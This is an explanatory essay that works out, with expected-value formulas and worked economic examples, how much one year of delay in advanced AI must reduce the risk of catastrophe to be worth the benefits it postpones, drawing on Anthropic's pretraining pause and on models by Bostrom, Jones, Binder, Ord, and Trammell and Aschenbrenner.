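# How much must one year of AI delay reduce the risk of catastrophe to be worth its cost?

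## What is being weighed when AI is delayed by a year?

Delaying advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by a year postpones the good it would do, in medicine or in people's incomes, and some of that good may never arrive. But the delay also gives developers and governments another year to prepare, which may lower the chance that the launch ends in catastrophe. The break-even risk reduction is the fall in that chance, in percentage points, at which a one-year delay is exactly as good as no delay. The delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than this.

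Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recently made a small version of this choice. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict huge quantities of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the passage on the delay. Amodei's two main reasons were that Anthropic wanted better security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy, and better alignment, meaning that the system behaves as people intend. No security incident prompted the decision. Training moves from November to January, and Anthropic will wait longer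 if its progress on safety is still unsatisfactory by then, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will also try out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to research better ones.

Amodei treats the six weeks as a real sacrifice, since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The larger loss from going slowly is that people would wait longer for what AI could do for them. Amodei mentions medicine, science and the reduction of poverty, and wrote in the earlier *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. People can die waiting for a cure, as Amodei's father did only a few years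 before one came for his disease.

The other thing being weighed is the risk of catastrophe. Amodei thinks developers can change this risk through how carefully they train their systems, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he thinks, the risks can become "very small". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this rather than arguing for it. The complaint is partly justified when it comes to the size of the effect. Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. That may be true, but nobody can weigh "greatly" against a year of lost benefits without putting a number on it. A fall from 5% to 4% and a fall from 5% to 4.9% might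 lead to opposite decisions.

### A year for the whole world

One year of delay means that transformative AI arrives a year later everywhere. A delay at one company has a much smaller effect because its competitors carry on. Eli Lifland of the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's pretraining delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of two to three days. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic would have spent the weeks of the delay on later stages of training anyway, in which case it might not slow Anthropic down at all.

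Delaying AI worldwide for a year would take coordination that does not yet exist. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for such coordination. They said every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The break-even calculation assumes that everyone waits the same twelve months, so no country overtakes another. It therefore leaves out one of Amodei's chief objections to a pause, that authoritarian states might build AI first. If some countries waited and others did not, the calculation would need to include a further cost.

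Transformative AI here means AI capable enough to change the growth rate of the whole economy. One example is the "powerful AI" that Amodei describes in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can. Treating its launch as a single event is a simplification. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom concedes that advances and deployments may instead be gradual, but argues that a model with one launch date makes the structure of the problem clearer and that its lessons should carry over. That seems right for a first calculation. It is less safe if much of the benefit arrives early and most of the danger late, because a delay could then apply to the dangerous part alone.

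### Which catastrophe, and how much less of it

The word "catastrophe" covers events of very different severity. In the September essay, Amodei worries about a swarm of AI agents that takes over the internet and does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Most people would call that a catastrophe, but the world would recover from it. An existential catastrophe is any event that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. The obvious example is extinction, in which every human being dies. Other examples are a collapse with no recovery and a world in which people live on under the control of machines they can never remove.

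This calculation assumes that a catastrophe kills everyone and ends human wellbeing. The economist Charles Jones makes the same assumption in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a study of how much existential risk faster growth could justify, and sets the value of being dead at zero. If most people survived the disaster, less would be lost, and avoiding it would justify less delay. A future of lasting misery could be worse than extinction, so avoiding it could justify more.

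The baseline risk, p, is the probability of catastrophe if the world launches advanced AI now. People often confuse two ways of describing a reduction in p. A fall from 5% to 4% is one percentage point, or 20% in relative terms. A fall from 50% to 40% is also 20% in relative terms, but it is ten percentage points. So if a year of safety work would "cut the risk by a fifth", the benefit would be ten times as large in the second case as in the first. The break-even figure is in percentage points because each point removed prevents catastrophe in one more case out of a hundred, whatever the baseline risk.

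### Income, wellbeing and years of life

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for the past 150 years, doubling every 35 years. Jones supposes that advanced AI might raise growth to 10%, which would double income roughly every seven years, and acknowledges that this figure gives AI the benefit of the doubt. The first effect of a year's delay is therefore another year of growth at 2% instead of 10%.

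Income matters only for what it does for people, though. Economists call the wellbeing a person gets from a given level of consumption "utility", and they usually assume that the richer somebody is, the less another thousand dollars adds. How quickly this benefit shrinks matters little for small changes in income, but a great deal if everyone could become ten or fifty times richer. The standard formula sets the rate with a number, γ (gamma). Under log utility (γ = 1), each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit, so going from $40,000 to $80,000 a year is worth as much as going from $80,000 to $160,000. Under bounded utility, total wellbeing never passes a ceiling. The later comparisons use a bounded version with γ = 2, in which each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

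Comparing income with survival also requires putting a monetary value on being alive. Economists infer this value from what people pay for small cuts in their risk of death. Suppose that 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average this would save one life, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) in this group is $10 million. Jones starts from about that figure for a 40-year-old American with perhaps 40 years left, which comes to $250,000 for each year of life. He compares this with consumption of around $40,000 per person, which makes a year of life worth about six years of consumption. This ratio applies to small payments for small reductions in risk, so it can hold even though hardly anyone could give up six years' spending to gain one year.

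The same figure gives a value to the waiting year, the extra year that people live before launch when AI is delayed. Most people would spend it much as they spent the year before, and if the launch then went wrong, they would have had a year of life they would otherwise have missed. But Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, and some of them might have lived if AI had brought better medicine sooner.

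Because a delay moves good things into the future, the result also depends on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future wellbeing gets less weight. At 1% a year, wellbeing 70 years away counts half as much as wellbeing today, and at 3% the weight halves in about 23 years. Even a person who cares equally about every year has reason to discount money, since a dollar that arrives in a much richer world does less good than a dollar now. The utility curve already accounts for this, so applying a money discount rate to wellbeing would count the same effect twice. Bostrom's model also counts deaths directly, so its discount rate doesn't need to cover the risk of dying before the good things arrive. The rate reflects only what economists and philosophers call pure time preference, which means caring less about something merely because it comes later.

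The value of a delay also depends on whose wellbeing is counted. On a person-affecting view, only the wellbeing of people who exist now or will exist anyway matters. An impersonal view also gives weight to all the later generations who will exist only if humanity survives. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view for the paper and notes that it makes ordinary deaths stand out, while the impersonal view makes existential risk the central concern. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts, including those about growth and danger, and still disagree about how much one percentage point of safety is worth.

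The reference economy is a worked example that combines these quantities. It has 2% growth before launch and 10% after, a year of life worth six years of consumption, and a baseline risk of 5%. The first three numbers are Jones's. The 5% is a round figure for illustration, and readers who think the risk is much larger or smaller can substitute their own.

### What a delay may do to growth

A year's delay could affect the economy in three different ways, and much of the disagreement about its cost arises because people have different ones in mind.

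The mildest kind of delay is a time shift, in which the same future path is reached later. People have the same income five years after a delayed launch as they would have had five years after an immediate one. Every cure and every doubling of income still comes, but twelve months late. Anthropic's rescheduling of a training run from November to January appears to be a delay of this kind.

With a permanent level loss, income grows as fast as before but stays a fixed percentage below the path it would have followed. This might happen if the delay broke up research teams or left power stations unbuilt, and nothing later made up for the loss. While growth is steady, a level loss can look the same as a time shift, because a shifted path also runs a fixed percentage below the original in every calendar year. If the boom eventually levels off, the shifted economy reaches the original plateau a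 year late and the gap closes, while the economy with a level loss settles on a lower plateau.

A permanent growth-rate loss means that income grows more slowly forever, so the gap keeps widening. Suppose the rules that caused the delay stayed in force and permanently slowed research, so that growth ran at 9.9% a year instead of 10%. Income would be about 1% lower than without the delay after ten years and roughly 9% lower after a century, with the gap still growing. A slowdown too small to notice in any given year can therefore outweigh the lost year itself. But a permanent loss is a strong assumption. It requires a reason why a twelve-month pause would still slow growth generations later, and a late start alone is not such a reason.

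### Whether to build it, and how long to wait

Whether to delay advanced AI by a year is a separate question from whether to build it at all. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. To decide whether to have the operation at all, the patient compares the rest of their life with surgery to the rest of their life without it. In the one-year question, the patient will have the operation and must decide how much safer it would have to be in twelve months to justify waiting. Somebody can strongly favour advanced AI and still accept the later date. Equally, a finding that a one-year delay does little harm doesn't support never building AI, which would give up the benefits altogether instead of postponing them.

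The other question is how long the best delay would be. Answering it requires a forecast of how fast the risk would fall with each further year of safety work. The break-even for a single year requires no such forecast. It is the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the delay, and one can compare it with what a year of work seems likely to achieve. If researchers solve the easier problems first, a first year of delay may be well worth it and a second may not. But Lifland holds that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If the work greatly reduces the risk only near the end, the first year might not look worthwhile by itself and still be a necessary part of a longer delay that is.

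## How is the break-even risk reduction calculated?

The calculation compares launching advanced AI today with launching it a year from now. The two choices are much the same gamble, except that a year of safety work may have improved the odds of the later one. The comparison uses expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

An immediate launch goes well with probability 1 − p, and a catastrophe counts as zero. Let W₀ be the value of the good future that follows, added up over all the years to come, with later years discounted. Launching now is then worth

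(1 − p)W₀

If the world waits, people first live through the waiting year, whose value is y. Suppose that the year's safety work lowers the probability of catastrophe by Δ (delta). The launch then succeeds with probability 1 − p + Δ and leads to a future worth W₁, measured from the new launch date. Because that future starts a year later, the one-year discount factor β (beta) scales it down. At a discount rate of 2%, β is about 0.98. Waiting is worth

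y + β(1 − p + Δ)W₁

Setting the two values equal and solving for Δ gives the break-even risk reduction, Δ*:

Δ* = [(1 − p)W₀ − y] / (βW₁) − (1 − p)

The fraction is the chance of success the later launch needs, and 1 − p is the chance it would have without safety progress. W₀ and W₁ are equal under a time shift, but they have separate symbols because a delay might leave the future permanently poorer.

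### A simple case

We can measure value in present years, where one present year is the value of a year lived as people live now. Suppose the good future is worth 100 present years whether it starts now or later, the waiting year is worth 1, the discount factor β is 0.98 and the baseline risk is 5%. The 100 is a round number chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow and doesn't come from the reference economy. At this discount factor, today's life going on forever would be worth 50 present years, so an endless life twice as good, for example, would be worth 100.

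Launching now is worth 95. The year of waiting is itself worth 1, so the later launch must be worth 94 for waiting to break even. Success a year from now is worth 98 today, so the later launch needs a 94/98 chance of success, or 95.92%. The chance is already 95% without any risk reduction, so the break-even reduction is about 0.92 percentage points, from a risk of 5% to 4.08%.

Considering successful and failed launches separately gives the same answer. Waiting loses one present year if the launch would succeed, because 100 present years become 1 + 98 = 99, and gains one if it would fail, because zero becomes one. With a 5% baseline risk, the expected loss is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 of a present year. Each percentage point of added safety is worth 0.98 of a present year, so the break-even risk reduction is 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92 percentage points.

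When W₀ and W₁ are equal (call both W), a shorter formula comes close:

Δ* ≈ (1 − p) × discount rate − y/W

In the simple case this is 0.95 × 2% − 1%, or 0.9 percentage points. The first term is the value lost by postponing a good future that has a 95% chance of arriving, and the second is the value of the year spent waiting. A better future shrinks only the second term. If W were 200 instead of 100, the exact break-even would rise to 1.43 points, but it would never exceed 1.94 points, however large W became. This limit exists because a better future increases both the loss from delay and the loss from a failed launch, and the two grow together. Bostrom finds a similar limit when choosing the best launch date: beyond a certain point, making life after the launch better hardly strengthens the case for launching at once.

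The baseline risk, p, has a fairly small effect on the break-even. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on whether countries would choose a moratorium out of self-interest, puts median forecasts of human extinction at around 5%. It uses 15% for a wider class of disasters that includes permanent loss of human control, partly because between 38% and 51% of some 2,700 surveyed researchers saw at least a 10% chance of such an outcome. Raising p from 5% to 15% in the simple case lowers the break-even only from 0.92 to 0.71 percentage points. If p is below 1%, a one-year delay would not be worthwhile even if it removed the danger completely, because the certainty of 99 present years is worth less than a more than 99% chance of 100.

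### Postponing the catastrophe

A delay postpones the catastrophe along with the benefits. People live through the waiting year before anyone knows how the launch will turn out, so y counts in full even if the launch fails. Bostrom's timing model likewise counts the years people live before the launch in full and multiplies only the years after it by the chance of success.

Leaving out the waiting year gives a break-even of 1.94 points in the simple case, more than twice the correct figure. A subtler mistake is to count the year only when the launch later succeeds. At a 5% baseline risk this hardly matters, since it gives 0.96 points instead of 0.92. At a 50% baseline risk, it gives about half a point when the correct figure is zero.

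At a baseline risk of 50%, the year lost if the launch succeeds balances the year gained if it fails. Launching now is worth 50, and so is waiting (1 + 0.98 × 50). Above 50%, a year's delay is worthwhile even if nobody makes progress on safety. At 60%, for example, launching now is worth 40 and waiting is worth 40.2.

This is a strange reason to wait, because it would apply again next year. If the risk never fell, the world would do best never to launch, and the threshold is 50% because today's way of life, continued forever, is worth 50 present years. In Bostrom's model, too, it is best never to launch when the initial risk is extremely high and safety work achieves next to nothing. The threshold also depends on how good the future would be. If success were worth 1,000 present years, a delay with no safety progress would be worthwhile only if the baseline risk were above 95%.

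### Binder's model of launch risk and background risk

The formula so far assumes that humanity is sure to survive the waiting year. But a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could wipe humanity out during that year, and a safe superintelligence might have prevented it. In Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom lists among the earlier work on timing, each year before the launch carries a background risk of extinction. The launch carries a one-off risk, which falls as safety work continues, and a successful launch ends the background risk. The aim is to maximise the chance that humanity survives both risks. The model assigns no value to an extra year of ordinary life in itself and does not discount the future.

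It is best to launch when another year of work would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as a year of background risk would lower the chance of surviving to launch. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and each year of work removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk, waiting is worthwhile until the launch risk falls to about 1%. At that point, another year would remove about 0.1 percentage points. A government that feared for its own survival might put the background risk at 1% a year instead. It would then launch at a risk of about 9%, sooner than would be best for humanity as a whole.

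Binder's trade-off fits into the break-even formula if y is zero and β is the probability of surviving the year. With a 5% baseline launch risk and a 0.1% background risk, a year's delay has to reduce the launch risk by about 0.095 points, roughly a tenth of the figure in the simple case. The figure is so small because Binder's model leaves out discounting for impatience, which accounts for most of the cost of waiting in the simple case. Adding the background risk to the simple case, which discounts at 2% and counts the value of the waiting year, raises the break-even only from 0.92 to 1.01 points. Background risk therefore adds little to the cost of delay at a 2% discount rate, although it is the main cost for someone who doesn't discount at all.

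### One gamble or many years of danger

The formula assumes that the risk is taken only once, at launch. Jones instead assumes that AI carries a constant yearly risk δ, so the chance of surviving T years of its use is e^(−δT). At 1% a year, forty years of use would mean a one-in-three chance of extinction.

Spreading the danger over time changes the calculation in two ways. First, people may enjoy much of the benefit before disaster strikes. Suppose the good future in the simple case arrives evenly, as two present years' worth of wellbeing every year, and a failed launch kills everyone fifty years later. By then people will have had about 64 of the 100 present years. Preventing the catastrophe saves only the other 36, so each percentage point of safety is worth less and the break-even rises to 2.7 points.

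In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find a similar pattern when they ask how much risk a benevolent planner should accept to have transformative AI. In one of their examples, AI raises growth to 30% a year, the planner discounts at 3%, and the benefits of extra income level off. The planner accepts at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. If extinction would come fifty years after the AI takes over, with almost no immediate risk, the planner accepts up to about 1.24%. These limits apply to a choice between building AI and never building it, so they don't measure the cost of one year's delay, but they show how much the date of a catastrophe can matter.

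A delay might also shorten the period of danger. This would happen if the danger ends on a fixed date, perhaps because someone develops a defence independently of the AI. Each year of delay would then remove a year of exposure, which at a yearly risk of 1% would cut the total risk by about one percentage point, before any safety work. If the danger instead lasts for ten years after the launch, whenever that is, a delay only postpones it.

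*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) calculates a break-even of this kind for a one-year pause in science. The pause delays by a year the start of a "time of perils" in which small groups can engineer deadly viruses. Clancy imagines a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. A year of science raises the grandchild's lifetime wellbeing by about 0.125% through income and 0.261% through health. It also exposes the child to one more year of danger, and if the child dies, the grandchild is never born. Because the child's death would mean the loss of both lives, the pause breaks even when the extra risk of death is half the total benefit, or about 0.2% a year. Clancy's preferred full model gives 0.12%. Both figures are far below 0.92 points, partly because an ordinary year of science brings much smaller gains than the AI boom in the simple case.

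The danger may also build up during development, before any final launch. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this case, in which the timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Researchers who pause later can study stronger models, which may make their work more productive, and less of what they learn goes out of date because less development remains. In one version of the model, half of what researchers know about safety survives each unit gain in capability. But by the time of a later pause, the world has already run risks that an earlier pause would have reduced. A year of delay could therefore reduce risk by quite different amounts depending on when it came, even if the break-even stayed the same.

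### When a failed launch is not worth zero

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) defines an existential catastrophe as one that kills everyone or permanently sets global welfare to about zero. A value of zero can therefore also represent a world where people survive but their lives contain almost nothing worth having. Outcomes better or worse than this need their own values.

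If a failed launch is worth L instead of zero, and W is the same with or without the delay, the formula becomes

Δ* = {(1 − β)[(1 − p)W + pL] − y} / [β(W − L)]

W − L is what the world gains when a launch succeeds instead of failing. The smaller this gap, the less each percentage point of safety is worth, and the more of them a delay has to deliver. With the other numbers from the simple case, the results are:

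| Outcome of a failed launch | Value in present years | Break-even (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone dies | 0 | 0.92 |
| Half of humanity survives and lives as people do now | 25 | 1.26 |
| Half of humanity survives and enjoys the full good future | 50 | 1.94 |
| Lasting misery, as bad as the good future is good | −100 | 0.41 |

Bostrom handles partial survival more simply, by treating p as the expected share of humanity that dies. A 5% chance of killing half of all people then counts as 2.5%. This matches the third row of the table, where the survivors lose nothing. That seems optimistic for a world controlled by a misaligned AI, so the second row is probably a better guide. Bostrom has reason to allow for some survivors, since it is far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. But even a small chance of lasting misery raises the expected loss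 again, so a reader who takes both possibilities seriously could end up close to the original 0.92.

### Extra aversion to extinction

Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. Expected value doesn't capture this caution, because it treats a 1% chance of losing 100 present years as being as bad as losing one for certain. To allow for it, one version of Bostrom's model raises each person's discounted total of good years to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics, so that the first years count for more than later ones. Applying the same curve to the simple case lowers the break-even from 0.92 to about 0.56 points. It falls because a cautious person puts a high value on the waiting year, which is certain and is all the time that those who would die at the launch get.

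Growiec and Prettner argue that humanity may be less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk their own deaths. When people die separately, the survivors can have children and continue the population, but extinction leaves no survivors. They suggest that a consistent aversion of this sort would add to the discount rate. For a one-year delay, however, a higher discount rate increases the loss from waiting and so raises the break-even, when more caution about extinction should lower it. It is better to give the catastrophe itself more weight. For example, counting the loss from a failed launch double is the same as setting L at −100 in the table, and lowers the break-even to 0.41 points.

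Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to decide whether to delay AI, and the careers of such people suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. Someone who actively enjoyed taking that risk would want a delay to reduce it by more than 0.92 points before agreeing to wait.

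## What if growth is only postponed?

The simple case assumed that the good future was worth 100 present years. The reference economy instead calculates that value from growth and the value of life. Delay does no lasting harm in this model, because the AI boom starts a year late but still runs at 10%, and the economy grows at its ordinary 2% in the meantime.

Under log utility, a year lived at c times today's income gives a person 6 + ln c units of wellbeing, where ln is the natural logarithm. The 6 comes from Jones's estimate that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Annual growth of 10% adds 0.1 units each year, so a year of life is worth 6 units at the launch, 7 after ten years of boom and 8 after twenty.

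Adding up all future years at a discount rate of 2% gives the value of a launch that succeeds today:

W₀ = 6/0.02 + 0.10/0.02² = 300 + 250 = 550

The 300 comes from today's standard of living continuing forever, and the 250 comes from the boom. So more than half of what a failed launch would destroy is life at today's standard.

If the world waits, the waiting year is worth 5.95 units, slightly under 6 because discounting within the year takes away more than 2% growth adds. People are then 2% richer at the launch, so a success is worth a little more:

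W₁ = 6.02/0.02 + 250 = 551

The one-year discount factor is 0.9802. With a 5% baseline risk, the break-even formula gives

Δ* = (0.95 × 550 − 5.95) / (0.9802 × 551) − 0.95 = 516.55/540.09 − 0.95 ≈ 0.0064

or 0.64 percentage points. A year's delay is worthwhile if it brings the risk from 5% to below about 4.36%. If it brought no safety at all, it would cost each person about 3.5 units, the equivalent of seven months of life at today's standard. Other discount rates give quite different figures.

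The result is lower than the 0.92 points of the simple case mainly because the economy keeps growing during the delay. A year of 2% growth is a fifth of the growth in a boom year, so people reach every later income 0.8 years late instead of a full year late. If income did not grow during the delay, everything afterward would happen exactly one year later, and the break-even would be 0.82 points.

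### A late boom or a smaller economy

A year at 2% instead of 10% leaves income 7.7% lower than it would have been. Both paths then grow at 10%, so the gap never closes and never widens. Starting from consumption of $40,000 per person, the figures are:

| Years from now | Launch now | Launch in a year | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $44,200 | $40,800 | 7.7% |
| 10 | $108,700 | $100,400 | 7.7% |
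| 40 | $2.18 million | $2.02 million | 7.7% |

In the third column, people reach each income 0.8 years late. Being about 8% poorer forever sounds far worse, but with steady exponential growth it means the same incomes and the same loss. With log utility, a 7.7% cut in income lowers utility by 0.08 units every year, however rich people have become, and at a 2% discount rate those losses add up to 4 units. The exact loss if the launch succeeds is 3.96 units, because the gap takes the first year to open.

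An economy might also catch up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes how a single AI lab could do so. In its model, the lab's computing power doubles every six months even while the lab holds back, so a lab that starts a year late has four times as much at every stage. If it still used half of its computing power for capabilities research, it would work twice as fast as it originally would have at the same stage, because in the model four times the computing power doubles the speed of research. It would then recover some of the lost time. If it used only one eighth, it would repeat its original research path, reach every milestone exactly twelve months late, and have the rest free for safety research.

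If the whole reference economy returned to its original path after ten years, the break-even risk reduction would fall from 0.64 to about 0.07 points. This catch-up would require chips and power stations to be built on schedule during the pause. If the pause deterred the people who pay for them, the lab might have no extra computing power to catch up with.

The cost also depends on the period over which it is measured. Under one policy in the same paper, the lab does only safety research at first, then repeats the original path while putting all its spare computing power into safety. Customers lose all the value of AI services over the first two years, but only 13% of it over five years.

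### A ceiling after forty years

Growth of 10% a year would multiply income by 22,000 in a century, so it probably has to slow at some point. If it stops after 40 years, people will be about 55 times richer than today. Jones notes that Americans now live about 50 times better than people in the least developed countries, so the gain would be similar in size to that gap.

A year at the ceiling is worth 10 units, compared with 6 for a year today. The world reaches the ceiling in year 40 if it launches AI now, and 0.8 years later if it waits. After that, the delay no longer affects anyone's income, so the time shift is no longer equivalent to a permanent loss in the level of income.

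At a 2% discount rate, the ceiling lowers the break-even from 0.64 to 0.41 points. The fall is modest because discounting already gives little weight to the years after the gap closes. Now suppose instead that every year counts equally and that civilisation lasts a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical species. The delay costs a successful launch 0.8 years at the difference between 10 units and 6, or 3.2 units. Allowing for the 5% of launches that fail, where people gain the waiting year, the expected loss is 2.7 units. A successful launch is worth about ten million units. The break-even is therefore

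Δ* ≈ 2.7/10,000,000

or about 3 in ten million, which is 0.00003 percentage points.

The loss from the delay stays at 2.7 units however long the future lasts, while the value of survival grows with every added year. The break-even reduction in risk would be 0.30 percentage points if civilisation lasted only a century, and 0.028 if it lasted a thousand years. Bostrom similarly argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would outweigh a delay of more than ten million years.

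The whole loss from delay falls within the first 41 years, when people are a little poorer than they would have been, so you can accept that the cost is small without believing a million-year forecast of income. The million years matter only because a catastrophe would destroy them. But the calculation assumes that civilisation ends on the same date whether or not AI is delayed.

### Ord's four changes to the future

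In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord offers a more general way to compare changes of this kind. He draws humanity's future as a curve whose height is the value of human life at each moment, and the area under the curve is the total value of the future. He doesn't discount later years. The method works only if value can be added up across periods, so it can't be used with, for example, the view that what matters is the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives.

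Ord then considers four simple ways to alter the curve, all of which keep the end date the same. In the formulas, v₀ is the value of a year now, vτ is the value of the final year, v̄ is the average value of a year and τ is the number of years left.

| Change | What happens to the curve | Opposite | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Every later stage comes δt years sooner | Delay | (vτ − v₀)δt |
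| Speed-up | Everything happens γ times as fast | Slow-down | (vτ − v̄)(1 − 1/γ)τ |
| Gain | Every year is better by a fixed amount, δv | Loss | τδv |
| Enhancement | Every year is γ times as good | Diminution | (γ − 1)v̄τ |

The formulas for advancements and speed-ups are approximations for small changes. Ord derives the one for advancements by dividing the future into pieces. If all progress jumps ahead by a year, people skip a year at today's level, and since the end date is fixed, they gain an extra year at the final level. The middle of the curve only moves earlier, so its shape doesn't matter. With a one-year delay, people instead spend an extra year at today's level and lose a year at the final one. In the ceiling economy, where the delay is 0.8 years, the formula gives a loss of 0.8 × (10 − 6), or 3.2 units, compared with an exact figure of 3.19.

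In Ord's terms, a time shift is a delay, and a permanent fall in growth from 10% to 9.9% is a slow-down with γ = 0.99. A permanent level loss is harder to classify, because Ord's curve measures value and the loss is in income. With log utility, a fixed percentage cut in income lowers wellbeing by the same amount every year, which Ord calls a loss. If wellbeing instead rose in proportion to income, the same cut would be a diminution. Ord notes that an advancement acts just like an enhancement if value grows exponentially, which is another form of the equivalence in the income table, but he doubts that value could grow that way for very long.

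The formula for advancements is the only one of the four without τ. Lowering extinction risk resembles an enhancement, because it raises the expected value of the entire future by some proportion. For example, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% increases that expected value by 1.25%, whether the future lasts a thousand years or a billion. Ord therefore estimates that if humanity could expect a million more years, advancing all progress by one year would be about as valuable as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. The ceiling economy gives a smaller number partly because a year of life today is already worth 60% as much as a year at the ceiling, while Ord's rough comparison fits a future far better than the present.

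An event that seems to change the whole future may only delay or advance it. Ord's test is whether the same thing would have happened later anyway. People invented agriculture independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever did it first probably brought history forward without permanently changing its speed. A one-year delay to AI passes the same test fairly easily, because many companies are trying to build the same technology, and a discovery that one of them doesn't make this year can probably still be made next year.

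### Would the end come later too?

The end date may depend on how fast humanity progresses. The sun will burn out, or a large asteroid will hit the Earth, regardless of human progress. But people might also invent a weapon and destroy themselves with it soon afterward, or use up resources they cannot replace. In those cases slower progress postpones the end as well.

If the end date moves with progress, a one-year delay adds a year at today's level and takes nothing away. Ord's formula for the value of an advancement becomes −v₀δt, so a delay is worth +v₀δt. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Ord compares advancing progress in this case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer. Delaying progress is like adding an extra song near the start.

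The break-even calculation already assumes that a year's delay postpones a failed launch by a year. Suppose the end of the million-year future also comes 0.8 years later in the ceiling economy. People then keep the 8 units they would have lost at the end, so a delay before a successful launch gains them 4.8 units instead of losing them 3.2. The break-even becomes about minus 5 in ten million, which means a year's delay would be worthwhile even if it made the launch very slightly more dangerous.

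Ord doesn't try to settle which kind of end is more likely, but points out that advancing progress can be good on average even if a fixed end is unlikely. If the final years were ten times as good as the present ones, a 10% chance of a fixed end would be enough. In the ceiling economy, the final years are only two-thirds better than the present, so a delay without any safety benefit is bad on average only if the chance of a fixed end is above about 64%.

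Ord suspects that economists have overlooked this question because progress often continues forever in their models. The 0.64-point figure comes from such a model. At a 2% discount rate, though, a year of life 500 years from now has less than one 20,000th of the weight of a year now, so an end to progress later than that would make almost no difference. For someone who doesn't discount, such an end can determine whether a delay is good or bad.

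### Objections to the extra year

Ord's argument for a moving end assumes that an extra year of the present is worth having. One reader objected that factory farming may cause more suffering than human lives contain good. If so, and if progress will eventually end factory farming, then v₀ is negative and it would be better to skip the current track. Ord accepted that this could be right, but noted that it is very different from the usual case for progress. The reference economy counts only human wellbeing, so it cannot be used to answer the objection. Anyone who holds this view should put a lower or even negative value on the waiting year, which raises the break-even.

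Another reader doubted that anything people do today can make a measurable difference after a few centuries. This is a problem for the benefit from a moving end, since people would receive it only at the end of history. It matters much less for the fixed-end figure of 3 in ten million, because the loss of income falls within 41 years. However, doubts about the distant future would reduce the value of avoiding extinction if they meant that humanity was unlikely to last long anyway.

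A third reader defended Ord by showing that the result doesn't depend on a neat curve or a known end date. Suppose that progress moves up and down at random and that the yearly chance of extinction depends only on the current level of progress. The expected value of the future is then the value people enjoy before they reach some higher level, plus the value of the future from that level onwards multiplied by the chance of getting there. If people are almost certain to get there anyway, jumping ahead only loses them the years in between, but if they might go extinct on the way, it could save them.

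Trammell and Aschenbrenner analyse the risk of catastrophe while technology advances. In their basic model, the yearly risk depends on the level of technology, as it might if the danger came from weapons that already existed. A sudden advance then shortens the time people spend at a dangerous level, and a delay lengthens it. If technology stayed at one level forever, catastrophe would eventually be certain, however small the yearly risk. They imagine sending the world back to 1924. Life might be safer at first, but people would have to get through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

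To a person who doesn't discount, even a small risk of this kind matters more than the postponed growth. The break-even of 0.095 points from Binder's background risk is about 3,500 times the figure from the ceiling economy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 per year. If AI could remove a risk at that upper limit, a year's delay would still do about four times as much harm by prolonging the risk as by postponing growth.

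The danger may instead come from taking each new step. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare this with a series of experiments, each of which might destroy the world. Bringing forward or postponing the experiments doesn't change the chance that one of them goes wrong. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* includes both kinds of danger. While a lab pauses, it avoids the risk of training a stronger model, but the models already in use can still cause harm.

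Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that people who care about long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster. In the 2025 version of their paper, they find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is a serious argument against stopping progress altogether, but a weaker one against delaying AI by a year, because their basic result requires every technology that affects the risk to be sped up or delayed together.

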